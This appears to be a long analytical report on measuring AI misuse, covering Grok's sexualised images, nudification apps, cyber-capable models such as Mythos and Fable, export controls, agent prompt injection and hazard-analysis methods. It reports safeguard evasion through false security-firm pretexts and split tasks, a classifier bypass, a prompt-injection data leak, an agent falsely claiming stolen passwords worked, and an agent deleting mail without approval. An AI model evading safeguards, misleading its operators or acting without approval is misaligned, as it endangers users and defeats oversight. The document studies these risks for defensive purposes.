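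The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning research group, randomly sampled 20,000 of about 4.6 million images posted between December 29 and January 8. It classified 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised, which implies about three million in all. An image counted as sexualised if it showed people in sexual positions, in revealing clothing such as swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. CCDH did not examine the original photographs or the prompts, so it couldn't tell whether anyone had consented, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*.

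Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 images, one to find images of women and another to classify those images as sexual or not, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the posts were sexualised images of women, and described this estimate as conservative.

In a later, narrower study, Fontana and colleagues collected public conversations with Grok from February 19 to March 27 and looked for those in which a user explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok complied. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations, and a human annotator confirmed 1,526 of them. Since more than 1,100 were false alarms, the earlier counts, which relied on models with only limited human checking, may also contain many errors.

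| Count | Dates | Sample | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | December 25 to January 1 | 20,000 images | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| CCDH | December 29 to January 8 | 20,000 images, chosen at random | People in revealing clothing, sexual positions or sexual fluids | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | January 1 to 7 | 525,000 images | Sexualised women | At least 41% |
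| Fontana and colleagues | February 19 to March 27 | 50,041 conversations with an image | Explicit requests to sexualise a real person that Grok fulfilled | About 3% |

Sampling error explains little of the difference among the first three results. CCDH's 65% comes from a random sample of 20,000, so its margin of error is less than one percentage point. Differences in who counted as a subject matter much more. Of the people in minimal attire whom Bouchaud found, 81% looked like women, so about 43% of the images showed a woman in minimal attire. That is close to the 41% in the New York Times, which counted only women, though the agreement may be partly coincidence because the dates and definitions still differ.

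Small samples and different definitions also produced some much higher figures. The Guardian reported on a doctoral researcher's sample of roughly 500 posts, nearly three-quarters of which asked for non-consensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added. The researcher tried to judge consent, which the large January counts did not do. But a sample that small is weak evidence about millions of images, especially if the researcher found the posts by searching for such requests.

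The estimates for children are less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000. With so few cases, sampling error alone means the total could plausibly be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds further error.

### Three per cent of what?

Fontana and colleagues collected 2,039,067 conversations in all. Most were about something else, such as whether a news story was true. Grok made an image in 51,477 of them, and the researchers could still retrieve the images for 50,041. The same 1,526 cases therefore give two very different rates:

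1,526 ÷ 50,041 ≈ 3.05% of image conversations

1,526 ÷ 2,039,067 ≈ 0.075% of all conversations

A spokesperson for the company could truthfully say that fewer than one conversation in a thousand led to such an image. A critic could truthfully say that it happened in one image conversation out of every 33. (In 57 of the cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. Without them the first rate is 2.94%.)

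The second rate is almost useless for deciding whether the harmful use is core, because it would fall if more people asked Grok to check the news, even if image editing stayed the same. The relevant function is editing photographs of real people, which X could switch off separately. The 3% rate doesn't isolate that function either, because it covers all image conversations, including requests for cartoon cats. If a third of those conversations were edits of real people's photographs, the rate for that function would be about 9%. Fontana and colleagues do not report the actual proportion.

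Of the 19,998 people who asked for an image, 839 (4.2%) received at least one of the confirmed pictures. Nine of them accounted for a fifth of all cases, and the 170 who had more than one case accounted for 857, or 56%. This concentration partly supports what the company said about bad actors.

But it also shows the limits of punishing them. Suppose X had banned every one of these users immediately after their first confirmed case, and none had opened a new account. That would have prevented 857 − 170 = 687 cases, or 45% of the total. The other 839 were first cases, which only a safeguard on the request or the image could have stopped. (The sample may overstate this, since someone with one case in it may have had others outside it.)

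The risk depends on the number of victims, not on these percentages. The researchers captured about 55,000 conversations a day, an unknown fraction of the total, so 1,526 is a minimum for those five weeks.

### Why 65% did not simply fall to 3%

Some of the difference between the two headline figures is probably a real improvement, but the figures aren't enough to measure how much. On their own, they could suggest that X had almost solved the problem by March.

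CCDH would have counted a picture of an invented woman on a beach, or one of a man who had asked to see himself in swimming trunks. The later definition, from Fontana and colleagues, excludes the first picture because it doesn't show a real person. It also requires an explicit request for intimate imagery, so it excludes pictures that Grok made more revealing than the user asked.

The two studies also sampled differently. CCDH sampled from the full set of images, so a busy hour contributed more than a quiet one. Fontana and colleagues visited Grok's page at random times and took about twenty recent conversations on each visit, so a burst of abuse would have contributed less than its share. They also lost 1,436 conversations because the images were no longer available, and moderators may have removed some of those for being abusive. The lost conversations can't explain much of the gap, because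 the rate would have been below 6% even if all of them had been abusive.

The users and safeguards also differed. By February, only paying customers could make images through Grok's account, and X had promised to block revealing edits of real people. The 3% rate therefore applies to subscribers using a restricted tool, and it is uncomfortably high given that X had said it would block these edits.

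Fontana and colleagues rightly decline to infer any trend from their own data, because they have no comparable data from before the restrictions. But a rough calculation suggests that the rate did fall. If the rate under their definition had been only 3% in early January, fewer than one in twenty of CCDH's sexualised images would have met that definition. That is hard to believe, because users were openly asking Grok at the time to undress women in other people's posts.

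Users may also have adapted their requests to the filter. In late December, "bikini" was one of the most prominent words in the image requests that Bouchaud collected. In the later study, only 5.2% of the abusive conversations involved replacing clothes with swimwear, while 54.1% involved some other or broader change to a sexualised outfit, such as a bunny costume. Many users asked for a series of small edits, such as undoing two buttons or making a dress transparent. This is consistent with X blocking bikinis and users moving on to other clothes, but nobody applied these categories to the December requests, so the comparison is only suggestive.

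### Sites that sell undressing

The people who run clothes-removal sites do not claim to offer a general assistant. The first well-known app of this kind appeared in 2019. That year the Amsterdam company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and classified 96% of them as non-consensual pornography. The 96% is a share of the deepfake videos that one company found in 2019, when most people had no way to make one. It does not measure the share of today's image edits that are abusive, though people still quote it, often as if it described AI image tools in general.

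Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, examined how twenty popular clothes-removal sites presented themselves, what they offered and how they made money. Most were aimed specifically at undressing women, and some also offered to depict the person in a sexual position. An article from USENIX, which published the study, describes a site that advertises more than 100,000 daily users, commissions of up to 50% for people who bring in customers, and APIs that let buyers set up their own undressing sites.

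Kaylee Williams, a doctoral researcher at Columbia, reached a similar conclusion in an audit of 29 undressing apps. According to Fontana and colleagues, she found that the apps' features, marketing and ways of making money encourage non-consensual images. Bernard (2025) reports in *New Study Examines Features and Policies for 29 AI ‘Undressing’ Apps* that users often need only one photograph of the person's face.

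These audits are enough to judge whether the sites were designed and promoted for misuse, and mostly enough to judge how easy misuse is. They don't establish what share of use is misuse, because the researchers examined what the sites sell, not what customers uploaded. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports that the main address of Clothoff, a leading site, received 1.98 million visits in October 2025. A visit doesn't necessarily produce an image, and traffic figures can't show whether the person in an image consented.

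ISD's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), which examined users' own discussions, found that people who requested such pictures often wanted to control the target or humiliate her in public, as well as to get sexual gratification. People with those motives have little need for her consent. Together with the audits, this makes it somewhat more plausible that these sites would have little business without non-consensual pictures, but that is still a guess.

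### One model on two websites

Some people download an image model and adapt it instead of visiting a site. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) studied the adapted models that people share on the websites Civitai and Hugging Face. Each was trained further on pictures of one person so that it can produce new pictures of them. Some creators reported using as few as 20 photographs, and one tutorial advertised that the work takes 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

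Researchers found 34,439 models on Civitai that their creators had tagged "Celebrity", with almost 15 million downloads in total. At least one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The researchers labelled about 2,000 such models by hand, and 96% depicted women.

Not all of these models are for making sexual pictures. Creators had tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy" and 0.2% "nude". But Civitai forbids sexual depictions of real people, which gives creators a reason to leave off explicit tags, so the tags probably understate how many of the models are meant for sexual pictures. An assessor who used the tags to apply the test of design and promotion would be relying on the creators' own statements of purpose.

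The image models on Hugging Face are closer to a general tool with little measured abuse. The researchers compared adapted versions of Stable Diffusion, a popular free image model, on Civitai and Hugging Face. On Civitai, 799 of 7,119 (11%) were made to depict identifiable people. On Hugging Face, 11 of 3,872 (0.28%) were, and those 11 received 0.05% of the monthly downloads.

The two websites host versions of the same family of models, with much the same capabilities, so the share of harmful use depends heavily on the setting, including the host's rules and the people it attracts. The share on one website therefore does not show that the capability is harmless or that it is useful only for abuse.

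These figures make the contrast look clearer than it is. The researchers selected models somewhat differently on each website, and on Civitai they included only models adapted with one inexpensive method. Hugging Face's share was also higher for Flux, a newer and better image model released in August 2024. On Hugging Face, 14.5% of its adapted versions depicted identifiable people, compared with 35% on Civitai. People also run downloaded models on their own computers, so one download might lead to no pictures or to thousands.

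Outsiders can't make the same count for an image generator that delivers its pictures in private chats, as ChatGPT does. Grok looks bad partly because outsiders could count its images. That doesn't excuse the numbers, but it is a reason not to assume that a tool without such numbers is better.

### Which tests the data can settle

Share of use is the test that usage data can address most directly, provided that the researcher chooses a sensible denominator and can see a fair sample of the use. On Grok's public account, sexualised images were a very large part of the output in early January, and non-consensual ones were a few per cent of image conversations by March. Neither figure covers the app or the website. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that, according to the Internet Watch Foundation, people had used the app to make sexual images of children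 aged 11 to 13. People who want to make illegal pictures have a reason not to ask for them in a public thread, so the public share could be lower than the private one.

The data also give some evidence of how easy this use was. Before the restrictions it took little effort, since thousands of people got such pictures with a short public reply. Judging how easy it was afterwards requires knowing how often Grok refused. Fontana and colleagues can't supply that number, because they analysed only conversations in which Grok produced an image, and a refusal usually produces none. The 1,526 cases could be the 1% of requests that got past a good filter, or they could be all the requests made, with hardly any filter in place.

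To judge separability, an assessor needs to know how X's limits affected harmless edits. The New York Times and the attorneys general both thought the limits had reduced the number of images, but X also shut out everyone who didn't pay, which must have prevented many harmless edits too. A better test would apply only the ban on revealing edits and compare how many abusive and ordinary requests still succeeded. OpenAI reported both figures for its video filters before release, but nobody has published them for Grok's editor in use.

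Reading the requests can show whether the harmful use relies on the same operation as the beneficial one, which counting cases can't do. One user in the later study asked Grok to make a dress transparent red, and a shop might ask for the same dress in opaque red. In both cases, the editor changes the clothing in a photograph. Many of the other abusive requests, such as those for a new costume or a different camera angle, would also be ordinary on a fashion shoot. This overlap supports treating the harmful use as core to the capability, and it explains why a filter that looks only for explicit words will miss much of the abuse.

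A count of images doesn't measure their severity. CCDH's total of sexualised images counted a consenting adult in swimwear the same as a child in swimwear, although the group also reported children separately. Indicator describes a request to put a bikini on a photograph of a woman who had just been killed. How long a picture stays up also matters. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research* reports that 29 of the 101 images of children in CCDH's sample were still public on January 15, a week after the sampling period ended.

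X could fill most of these gaps, since it can see the refused requests, the deleted pictures and the private use. In late 2025, Fontana and colleagues applied for data to study the risks of Grok on X, using the procedure European law provides for researchers, but X rejected their application.

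## Releases of AI agents that can act on computers

An AI agent given a goal works through repeated steps on a computer, checking each result before choosing the next step, sometimes for days, whereas Grok completed a photo-editing request by making a picture. Hardly any of the agents' work happens in public, so outsiders can't count what agents do as they counted Grok's pictures. They depend on tests, developers' own reports and accounts of particular incidents.

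### What an agent adds to a model

A language model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer adds a program that treats some of that text as commands for tools such as a web browser, runs the commands and returns the results to the model. Accounts let the agent act in somebody's name, such as by sending email from that person's address. Memory, which may be just a file of notes, lets the agent continue a task too long for the model to take in at once.

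When Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, it said that Stripe, a payments company, had used the model to convert 50 million lines of code in a day, a job that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Anthropic also said that keeping notes improved the model's play in a card game three times as much as it had improved an earlier Claude model's.

An agent's success at a long task depends heavily on how reliable it is at each step. If a task has 20 steps and a mistake at any of them ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 82% of the time. Real agents can notice and correct some mistakes, so these figures are only illustrative. But they show how a modest improvement in a model can make success likely on a long task that agents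 usually failed a year earlier, whether the task is converting code or breaking into a network.

### Finding flaws for repair and for attack

A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets someone do what the owner never meant to allow, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of it. Before a defender can repair the flaw or an attacker can use it, each has to find it by looking for the same mistakes in the code.

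Defenders write exploits as well as attackers, because a working exploit proves that the flaw is real. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, suggests that one of Anthropic's models raised few false alarms partly because it was so good at writing exploits. As with the lock pick, use becomes misuse only when someone runs the exploit on a machine whose owner hasn't agreed to it. This dependence on consent is also why laws on hacking tools are so awkward for security testers.

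Attackers can disguise misuse of an agent as legitimate work. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent, Claude Code, for espionage. According to Futurism, the operators got around the agent's safeguards by pretending to work for legitimate security firms. They also divided the work into pieces that looked harmless separately. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made a handful of decisions. Futurism reported that the group infiltrated dozens of targets, but Anthropic reported about thirty attempts and a small number of successes. The agent also sometimes misled its operators, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work.

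The false story was a workaround, so the campaign doesn't fully meet the test of ease. But it took little effort and is hard to block, because real security testers give the same explanation for the same requests. Nobody outside Anthropic could check most of the account, and some security researchers complained that it lacked the technical details needed to look for the same intruders elsewhere. Anthropic admits in the report that its safeguards failed, which makes the account more credible, although the report also advertises how capable its product is.

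### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not put its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

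Anthropic expected other developers, not all of them careful, to have similar models soon, so it first gave Mythos Preview to organisations that could repair widely used software. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the project, called Glasswing.

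Temporarily restricting access makes more sense for software flaws than it did for the bird flu papers, because the details of a flaw are of little use to an attacker once people have installed a repair. For flaws not yet repaired, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. It can later use the hash to prove what it knew in April without having revealed anything at the time.

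Anthropic attributed the model's hacking ability to its general skill at coding and reasoning. If that is right, the hacking ability is hard to separate from the useful skills in the model itself. Developers of a biology model could leave certain viruses out of its training data, but a model that can repair code will also be able to identify how the code can fail.

UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, ran its own tests of Mythos Preview. When told to attack vulnerable networks and given access to them, the model carried out multi-stage attacks that would take professionals days. No security staff were defending the test networks, so the result doesn't establish how the model would do against a well-defended bank.

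In June, Epoch AI combined about fifteen sets of test problems, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Sceptics who had argued that the model was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were relying on results from an earlier internal version.

The improvement in finding flaws was harder to measure. Across 21 organisations, the number of recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing had also paid for extensive searching, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had reportedly already used other AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised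 four false alarms.

Mythos Preview made attacks easier more than it made new kinds of attack possible. CEPA's *The Myths of Mythos*, a sceptical commentary, argues that the model makes flaws easier to find and exploit, and that the major intelligence powers have probably had similar abilities for years. This is reassuring about those powers, which gain little from an easier way of doing what they already do, but less so about criminals who could never have hired an intelligence agency's staff.

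### Claude Fable 5 and its weaker substitute

On June 9, Anthropic released one new model in "two configurations" (Anthropic, 2026, system card). Claude Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners, and Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with more safeguards.

Fable's main safeguard is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation. If a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is notified. Anthropic didn't try to judge each user's intentions because, it explained, the same queries can help a security professional and be dangerous coming from someone else.

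Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published three weeks later, divides security requests into benign, ambiguous and harmful. Building a chain of exploits is harmful, and finding vulnerabilities is ambiguous. Fable's classifiers block both. They also block a wide margin of requests that are probably innocent, so that a user who gets past them will usually reach only something harmless.

Anthropic reported that the classifiers stopped Fable from making any progress on a set of hacking tests in which nobody tried to evade the classifiers. Outside testers who did try spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. UK AISI had made progress towards one in a brief trial.

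It is less clear how much the classifiers hinder legitimate users. Anthropic's early data showed that more than 95% of sessions never switched to the weaker model, but this figure has the same weakness as counting Grok's abusive pictures as a share of all its conversations. If security engineers accounted for 2% of sessions, the classifiers could interrupt every one of theirs and the figure could still be true. A company representative conceded in Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) that some harmless requests would be blocked at first. The harmful use therefore looks quite separable from legitimate use for most customers, but not for people who repair software for a living.

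### The June export-control order

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department that barred foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government acted after researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes both sides' accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the bypass enabled "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

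Both sides may have been describing the same exchange. Listing the flaws in a program is the first step in either repairing or attacking it, and a model's list doesn't show which will follow.

Anthropic later tested older and weaker models on the flaws in Amazon's report. Many of them, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that anyone can download, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code to demonstrate an exploit, and every model tested could do that too. These results support the company's claim that the bypass gave attackers little they didn't already have. But Anthropic had meant its classifiers to block requests to find vulnerabilities, so the safeguard had failed by the company's own standard, even if the failure did little harm.

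If other models can do the same thing, that is a good reason to think one release adds little risk. But if every developer relies on this argument, none has to restrict anything.

Nearly 150 security leaders asked the government to reverse the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). In their letter, quoted by DIGIT, they called Mythos-class models "quite good" at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". Alex Stamos, who organised the letter, said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that nobody could give Fable the whole Linux kernel and ask for every security bug. He added that only the Mythos models could turn a demonstration into a fully automatic attack.

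Export law was a poor fit for the problem. It sorts people by nationality, which is weak evidence of whether they want to repair a program or attack it. The law firm Mayer Brown noted in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that Commerce had advised three times since 2009 that using software remotely is not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued over the order. Rozenshtein thought the legal authority was at least plausible, depending on whether the government meant to control the model's weights (the numbers that make it up), its dangerous outputs or all access to it. Peter Swire, a privacy-law scholar, told Scientific American that the real aim was to stop everyone, including Americans, from using the models.

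On June 26 the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupted harmless coding more often. The company didn't say how much more often, so outsiders can't weigh the added interruptions against the improvement in blocking. For its video filters, OpenAI published both the rate of successful blocking and the rate of mistaken blocking.

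A less formal kind of control has remained since the episode. DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. The Center for American Progress calls the result licensing in all but name. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) noted in October that the government had not published the framework it was using. Developers therefore can't look up which capabilities will lead officials to intervene.

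### Security proofs and cheaper attacks

A model that understands code can also help write machine-checkable proofs that a program has certain security properties. Ordinary testing tries a program on some inputs, whereas a proof covers every input within its stated limits. For example, a proof might rule out memory errors on any input up to a certain size, but not cover larger inputs or other kinds of flaw. This work can be very slow for people; verifying seL4, the core of one small operating system, took about 20 person-years.

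To prove that code is safe, a model still has to look for weaknesses, and it may have to repair bugs first. But a finished proof helps a defender much more than an attacker, who mainly learns from it where not to look. A developer who wants to encourage the beneficial use can therefore put effort into this kind of work.

Attackers may not need the newest model or a new technique. They could combine automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial models.

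An old technique can do more harm when it takes less effort, because attackers can try it on more targets. Organisations that install security fixes promptly are less at risk from such attacks than the many that don't.

Counting proofs and attacks wouldn't show whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. A library with a security proof may protect millions of people or hardly any, and a reported attack may have failed. A rise in attacks with cheap open models also wouldn't show whether restricting Mythos worked. Attackers might choose those models because they couldn't get better ones, or because cheap models were good enough.

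### Consumer agents and strangers' text

In all these cases somebody chose to attack, but an agent that handles a person's mail can also cause harm when its owner asks for something ordinary.

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025. It could browse websites, fill in forms, and read the user's mail and calendar if the user connected them. The company warned in its launch documents about prompt injection, in which a stranger puts instructions for the agent into a web page or message. This works because the model receives the user's request and the stranger's instructions as text in the same conversation and has no reliable way to tell them apart. OpenAI trained the model to resist such instructions, made it ask before buying anything, and required users to watch it on some sensitive sites.

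Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, advised people to give the agent only the access a task needed. One of the riskier requests he described was to deal with overnight email without asking any questions, which is close to what many people want an email assistant to do.

In September 2025 the security company Radware demonstrated prompt injection on a related OpenAI product, a research agent connected to a mailbox. Once the user asked for help with the inbox, hidden instructions in a stranger's message led the agent to send out personal information. OpenAI had fixed the flaw before Radware published, and there were no known victims. Discussing its browser agent that December, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams, was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

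OpenClaw, which became popular in January 2026, gives its owner more freedom and has fewer safeguards. It is a free program by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger that runs on the owner's computer and can use files, mail and messaging apps. Its documentation warned users that no setup was perfectly secure. In February, Summer Yue, who worked on AI safety at Meta, asked her OpenClaw agent to suggest which messages to delete and to wait for her approval. It began deleting messages without her approval. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. Yue said the inbox was so large that the agent condensed its record of the conversation to save space and lost the instruction to wait.

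No one misused anything in that case. Yue used the program as intended, no outsider interfered, and the failure came from the memory that lets an agent handle long tasks. In a prompt injection, the wrongdoer is whoever wrote the message, so the company can't stop them by closing the user's account. A risk assessment divided into malfunction and misuse by users may leave out this outsider. The EU's definition of foreseeable misuse covers more because it includes interaction with other systems.

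Prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text that an agent reads, uses the same ability as legitimate use. People want an agent to act on what strangers write, for example by accepting an invitation or following the steps on a government form. The misuse can still be partly separated from the legitimate use. The programmer Simon Willison has pointed out that stealing data this way requires an agent that can see private information, read text from strangers and send something out, so removing any one of these abilities prevents the theft. An agent that summarises mail but can't send anything is much safer, though less useful.

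A filter that nearly always works may still let through many attacks. If ten million people had agents that each read 100 messages a day, and one message in 10,000 contained a planted instruction, the agents would encounter 100,000 planted instructions a day. If they resisted 99% of those, about 1,000 attacks would succeed each day, even though each owner would suffer one only about once in 27 years.

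### Chosen cases and interested witnesses

Reports like Yue's are vivid and give dates, but they are a poor guide to how common a harm is, because people rarely post about an agent that sorted their mail correctly. People also know what happened to Yue's inbox partly because a safety researcher losing control of an agent makes a good story.

Developers also choose what to report, and their interests can conflict. A company that wants customers and investors benefits from seeming to have built something powerful. CEPA suspects that some of the alarm over Mythos came from a publicity campaign meant to encourage regulation that suits the company. The company also benefits from seeming to have the danger under control. Statements that serve neither purpose, such as Anthropic's admission that its new classifier hindered ordinary programmers, deserve more trust.

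Independent tests help, but the testers usually need the developer's permission and work with models in artificial settings. The evidence is still weakest on what share of use is malicious. Anthropic keeps records of all traffic to its Mythos-class models for 30 days, so it could in principle estimate what share of security requests were malicious. It hasn't published an estimate and would have trouble making one, because a skilled attacker's requests look like a security tester's.

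### Wide release or restricted access

Those who favour wide release argue that attackers will get good tools whatever the rules are. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, wrote during the June dispute that defence improves when defenders find the same bugs as attackers and fix them faster. Another executive told SC Media that policy binds defenders but not attackers. In August, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* warned that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread within months, and that defenders had limited time to prepare.

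SpecterOps (2026), a security firm that signed OpenAI's letter, gives an example from its own history. PowerView, a tool that professional attackers used to explore company networks, became the basis for BloodHound, which maps the routes an intruder could take. Defenders can use the same map to decide which routes to block. The example is fair, though the firm sells security work and so has an interest in the argument.

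Wide release can mean selling access to anyone or publishing the weights so anyone can run the model. Publishing the weights has advantages over paid access. A hospital could search its own software without sending the code to another company, and a government order to the developer could not suddenly cut off the hospital's access to the model. Independent researchers could also study the model without asking permission.

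The main objection is that developers lose control of the weights once they publish them, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Someone running a model at home can remove its classifiers, and the developer has no account to close. Anthropic discovered the 2025 espionage campaign because the group used its service. If the group had used a downloaded model, no company would have been in a position to notice.

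Restricted access also gives defenders time to repair flaws. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a policy paper that treats the model as an urgent national security risk, describes Glasswing as "differential access", meaning that defenders get a capability before others do. Epoch AI expected that if Mythos's abilities became widely available, organisations would have to repair flaws much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks. Volunteers who maintain small programs in their spare time can't easily speed up their repairs.

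But someone has to choose which defenders get access, and large companies are the easiest to vet. Small hospitals and volunteers may depend on software that no partner is checking. Anthropic has gradually given more defenders access, and in October it opened a programme through which security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access.

The case for restricting a model is strongest when it is clearly more capable than what attackers can already get and there is a backlog of flaws to repair. The case weakens as other models catch up, because the restriction then mostly inconveniences people who obey it. The evidence in the Amazon report fell well short of justifying a worldwide shutdown of Fable. A limited release was the better choice for Mythos Preview in April, when thousands of serious flaws were still unrepaired.

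## How to analyse the hazards of a capability

A developer choosing between a limited and a wide release has to work out what could go wrong before it hurts anyone. Engineers who design presses and saws have had the same problem for much longer, and their methods don't require them to decide whether an accident would be the user's fault.

### Machines and the people near them

ISO/IEC recommend five steps. The designer identifies the likely users and anyone else the product affects, then its intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Next the designer lists every hazard that could arise between installation and disposal, and estimates the risk from each. If a risk is not tolerable, the designer reduces it until it is.

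The maker's statement of purpose does not control the analysis, even though the intended use comes before the hazards in this order, because the designer considers misuse in the same step as intended use and puts the hazards from both on one list. ISO/IEC note that people who work in consumer safety increasingly use the term "reasonably foreseeable use" to cover both intended use and foreseeable misuse.

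The general standard for machinery, ISO 12100, is more detailed. Malaysia adopted it unchanged as Standards Malaysia's *Safety of machinery* (2012). Designers who follow it look for hazards that arise when the machine malfunctions and also when it works normally, which is when a core affordance causes harm. They assume that any hazard without a protective measure will eventually hurt somebody. The standard's examples of foreseeable misuse include carelessness, acting under pressure to keep the machine running, and taking the "line of least resistance".

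Designers also have to consider why people might defeat a safeguard, for instance because it slows them down. If an image filter keeps blocking a swimwear shop's catalogue, the shop's staff have a legitimate reason to look for a workaround, and a harasser can copy any they find.

The machinery standard is less helpful with malice. A guard serves the interests of a printer who reaches into a running press, because he doesn't want to lose a hand, but a harasser wants the harm and will keep testing the guard until it fails. Software engineers have more experience with people who deliberately try to defeat safeguards.

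### Misuse cases

In software engineering, a use case is a short description of how somebody gets something done with a program. For example, a shopkeeper uploads a photograph of a model in a grey jacket, asks for the jacket in blue, and downloads the result. A misuse case uses the same format to describe something the program's owner doesn't want. For example, a man uploads a photograph of a colleague, asks for a nude version, and downloads the result. The two cases differ only in the instruction and the colleague's lack of consent, so an engineer comparing them can see that blocking uploads would stop both.

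Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues adapted this method to AI in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022) so that developers could assess a system without knowing everything people would use it for. They wrote for the first version of a NIST risk framework, when GPT-3 and DALL-E 2 were leading examples of general systems.

Under their guidance, a team starts by listing beneficial uses beyond the planned one, for example by checking what competitors' customers do. This matters because a legitimate unplanned use can still be riskier than the planned one. The team then lists misuse cases with security staff, and some people play the attacker. For each case, the team records whether somebody is attacking the AI system or using the system to attack somebody else. The results go into the risk assessment, and managers decide which uses to forbid or restrict. The team looks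 for misuse cases at every major stage of development and at least once a year.

Barrett and colleagues count accidents by authorised users as misuse, so a team doesn't have to guess anyone's motive before listing a case. The advice is now four years old, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that most organisations still do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

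### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Many older methods of hazard analysis trace an accident back to a part that failed. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, treats accidents as failures to keep a system within safe limits. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) uses STPA partly because a system can become dangerous through the way its parts interact, even if every part works. For example, an image editor can accept a photo of a user's colleague, follow the instruction to undress them, and return the picture without any part failing.

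An STPA analyst starts by identifying losses, which are outcomes that the system's stakeholders consider unacceptable. For a photo-editing tool, one loss is that a fake nude humiliates someone. The analyst then identifies hazards, which are system states that lead to a loss when conditions are bad. Here the hazard is that the tool returns an intimate picture of a real person who has not consented to it. Inverting the hazard gives the constraint that the tool must never return such a picture.

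The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what can act on the system and what information they get back. The editor might have one filter on requests and another on pictures, moderators who close accounts, and managers who decide what the filters block. Complaints and logs provide the information.

The analyst goes through each control action and asks how it could be unsafe. Somebody might omit it, take it when they shouldn't, take it too early or too late, or stop too soon. For example, a filter might miss a picture, or a moderator might remove one only after the victim's colleagues have seen it.

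Finally, the analyst writes loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe action might happen. Suppose the moderators read every complaint but can't change the filters, while the managers who can change them see only a monthly count of closed accounts. The count looks good, so the managers leave the filters alone. Users can still undress people with the editor, even though the moderators and managers have all done their jobs.

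Some evidence suggests that STPA works for AI. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that STPA can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss. Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to an imaginary company whose staff use an AI coding agent, and found that slow monitoring can make an otherwise sound control useless. Both studies were done on paper, so they can't show that companies using STPA have fewer accidents.

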